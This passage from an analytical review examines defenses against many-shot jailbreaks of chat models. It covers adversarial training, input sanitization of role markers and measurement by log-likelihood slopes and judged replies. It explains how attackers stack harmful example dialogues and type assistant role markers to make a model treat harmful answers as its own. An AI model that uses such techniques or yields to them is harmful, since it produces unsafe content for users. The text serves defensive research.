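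Ackerman and Panickssery write that the resistance doesn't generalize beyond the training set without the training prompts that use invented markers. Varied markers might force a model to recognize the attack by its content instead of its format. This is plausible, but their published tables don't include a model trained without the invented markers.

Another possible cause is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Ackerman and Panickssery computed it only on the final safe reply of each attack. Anil and colleagues do not make clear whether their loss also covered the harmful answers in the prompt, which would have taught the model to write them. But when Ackerman and Panickssery added some of the invented assistant's replies to the loss, the slopes became even flatter. They abandoned this version because they feared it might teach the model bad behavior.

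### What an unchanged slope can hide

Anil and colleagues report only negative log-likelihoods for models trained on attacks, and don't count how often those models gave harmful answers. The difference matters because examples can make the wording of a harmful reply more predictable without making the model more likely to begin one.

Suppose the opening words of an insulting reply add 2 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) before training and 12 after it, regardless of the number of examples. Suppose also that the remaining words add 280 with one example and 250 with thirty, because the examples reveal the style.

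| | One example | Thirty examples | Slope | Chance of starting the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 282 | 252 | −0.033 | 14% |
| After training | 292 | 262 | −0.032 | about 1 in 160,000 |

In this invented case, training has almost eliminated the insult, but the slope has barely changed. The numbers are realistic in scale, since the NLL of harmful replies in Anil and colleagues' supervised experiment is roughly 250 to 310. Their unchanged slope is therefore weaker evidence of continued vulnerability than it seems, but it doesn't show that the training worked, because the examples may also have made the opening words more likely.

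Measuring the opening words separately would help, as would fitting a curve to success rates. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses a formula in which the log-odds of a successful attack are

$$a+bk_h+\text{terms for other features of the prompt}$$

where *k*ₕ is the number of harmful examples. After fitting the constants to some of the measurements, the researchers predicted success rates for other prompts with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. A tester could fit *a* and *b* before and after training. A lower *a* would mean that the model starts out safer, and a lower *b* that each example does less.

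Ackerman and Panickssery also generated replies and asked two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, whether each reply was appropriate, which makes their case stronger. The table averages the results from these two models for the longest attack on each dataset, which used 28 examples for the second new source and 48 for the others.

| Test | Official markers, before | Official markers, after | Invented markers, before | Invented markers, after |
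|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | 55% | 98% | 99% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 78.5% | 96% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Insults, training source | 3.5% | 98.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% |

Whatever happened to the slope, the training stopped nearly all of these attacks, including those from new sources.

### The projected failure near 256 examples

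With official markers, the trained model's slope was still negative on one dataset, the harmful requests from the training source. Ackerman and Panickssery believed jailbreaks begin at an NLL of 1 per token, and they estimated that the line would reach that level at about 2⁸ (256) examples, or some 32,000 tokens.

The estimate is very uncertain. At 48 examples, the logarithm of the trained model's NLL was 0.03, and it fell by 0.011 each time the number of examples doubled. At that rate, it would reach zero (an NLL of 1) after 2.7 more doublings, or at about 320 examples. But on the same dataset, the logarithm for the untrained model with invented markers had already fallen to −0.06, and 99% of that model's replies were still appropriate. If jailbreaks begin at −0.06 instead of zero, the trained model would not reach that level until about 14,000 examples.

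The failure could also occur with fewer than 256 examples if the slope gets steeper outside the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery argue against this, citing Anil and colleagues, who saw no change in slope in the hundreds of examples. But those models hadn't received this training, so that result is little evidence of how far the training's effect extends.

The projection should be easy to check. Ackerman and Panickssery believed that a direct test would require a prompt too long for the model, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. A test with 256 examples would need only a quarter of that length.

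### Removing role markers from users' text

Ackerman and Panickssery combined this training with input sanitization, their name for deleting the official role markers from users' messages. During training, a chat model learns that text after the assistant's marker is normally its own and that its own text follows the rules. An attacker who can type that marker can make a harmful answer look like something the model has already written. Once the markers are deleted, the whole invented conversation stays inside the user's turn.

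This measure alone stopped essentially all the harmful answers but only about a third of the insults (third column of the table of judged replies). An insulting reply to a harmless question may be harder to block this way because the model has no harmful request to recognize.

Training alone did better than removing the markers alone because it also worked on insults. Combining the two gave the highest or joint-highest NLL on every dataset, but it could hardly improve the judged replies because nearly all were already appropriate after training alone. The combination may matter more for longer attacks.

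Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing markers would help less in larger models. They think Llama-3.1-8B resisted partly because it couldn't interpret the unfamiliar markers, which a more capable model could do. Anil and colleagues' finding that Claude 2.0 learned to treat "banana" and "orange" as speakers supports this. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also put the official markers back, but can undo the training only by training the model again.

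### The cost to other abilities

A model could resist harmful examples simply by refusing more or by ignoring examples altogether. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for both:

- **Mistaken refusals.** They used 200 toxic requests and 200 harmless ones that sound toxic. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and about as many of the toxic ones.
- **In-context learning.** The model saw up to 64 examples that turned a row of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens", with no explanation. It learned the pattern as well as it had before training.
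- **Conversation.** Its MT-Bench score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within chance.
- **Style.** When the judges compared replies in ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's 52–59% of the time and the trained model's 18–23% of the time. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists.

The result on in-context learning is encouraging but narrow. The training data included number-sequence puzzles to protect this ability, and the test was another digit puzzle that looked nothing like an attack. A harder test would use a legitimate pattern that resembles an attack, such as forty lines of dialogue for a rude character in a play, and ask for the next line. A model that learned to break off after a run of insults might refuse to continue the play.

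The researchers also tried adding a pattern to the model's activations to mark text as the user's or the assistant's, which would avoid retraining the whole model. The pattern was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal use of the prompt.

### When safe examples stop working

Training can also remove the effect of a developer's examples. Anil and colleagues found that, after enough supervised training, adding examples of good behavior no longer made good replies more likely. This was true both for harmless questions with helpful answers and for harmful questions with harmless answers. In-Context Defense uses the second kind.

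Harmful examples still lowered the NLL of harmful replies. If the gardening help line ran on such a model, its developer could add ten polite examples and gain nothing, while ten insulting examples from a user would still make the words of an insult more likely. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on examples as a defense. It might also help explain why 20 refusals did so little for Claude 2.0, although Anil and colleagues don't make that connection.

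A more benign explanation is that the model had nothing left to learn from another ten examples, because it had just trained on hundreds of millions of tokens that included good replies in the style used for the test. If so, examples of a different kind of good reply, such as answers in rhyme, could still have an effect, but Anil and colleagues didn't test this. Ackerman and Panickssery's puzzle test shows that a model can resist harmful examples and still learn something new from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that safe examples still make their model safer.

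### Larger models and longer prompts

Meta has made the strongest claim for training on attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes supervised training on safe replies that follow examples of unsafe behavior, the same basic idea as in the other two studies. According to the paper, this greatly reduced violations, "effectively neutralizing" attacks with as many as 256 examples, with little or no increase in mistaken refusals.

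Outsiders can't reproduce the evidence because the benchmarks are internal to Meta. The published comparisons focus on the largest, 405-billion-parameter model and two unnamed competitors. The Llama model was safer than one of them but refused more harmless requests. Meta doesn't report a slope. Its testers found that a model can struggle to recover once it has begun to produce harmful content, and they expected longer prompts to make this more common.

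Tests of the smaller Llama models don't support the claim. Before Ackerman and Panickssery trained it further, their copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave inappropriate answers to 45% of harmful requests from one source after 48 examples, and insulted almost every user. Llama-3.1-70B also failed to resist 512 examples in Kim and colleagues' tests. The claim could still be true of the 405-billion-parameter model, or of attacks similar to the ones Meta used. If Meta gave the smaller models the same training, these results also show that such training can fail against attacks outside the developer's own tests.

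Arora and colleagues give a reason to expect larger models to be harder to train to resist harmful examples. They took small models trained on artificial text from five sources, trained them further on only one source, and tested whether examples could bring back the other four. A modest amount of this further training greatly reduced the weight the models initially gave the other sources but left their knowledge of those sources largely intact, so examples could still revive them. Larger models needed more training before the examples stopped working.

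The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. In Arora and colleagues' tests, DPO changed how well the models predicted text from every source, including the preferred one. It therefore affected more of what the models had learned, but somewhat weakened the behavior it was meant to encourage. These models had at most 114 million parameters, and the training prompts contained no attacks, so the results are only a rough guide to large chat models.

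Other researchers have trained models for safety in long prompts without measuring the slope. *LongSafety* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and other models on a dataset made for this purpose. Chen and colleagues compared attack success rates against SafeEnd with those against MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model on selected safety data. A success rate at one length can show which defense works better at that length, but not whether a longer attack would defeat it. Dai and Patel didn't establish which part of GPT-OSS-20B's training made it so resistant to harmful examples.

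### Whether the prompt still makes the model safe

A base model under URIAL is safe largely because of its prompt, so deleting the prompt removes most of the safety. Context distillation makes prompted safety harder to distinguish from trained safety, because it moves the prompt's effect into the weights. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a selective version that used a separate model's safety scores to determine whether to apply the method to each reply.

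Training against harmful examples also weakens the prompt's power to change the behavior. If Ackerman and Panickssery's model refuses after 48 harmful answers, the refusal comes from its weights and persists despite the prompt. Calling such a model "aligned by its prompt" would be misleading, even if a developer also gave it a safety prompt. An experiment on it would mainly measure the effect of the training.

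This defense requires changing the weights, so it isn't available to someone who wants to keep a base model unchanged and control it only with text. A model that ignored all examples also couldn't learn to be polite from three of them, so a developer needs a model that follows the developer's examples and disregards the user's. Role markers that users can't type make this possible in principle, because a chat model can learn to give developer text and user text different authority. The headings in a base model's prompt don't provide this protection.
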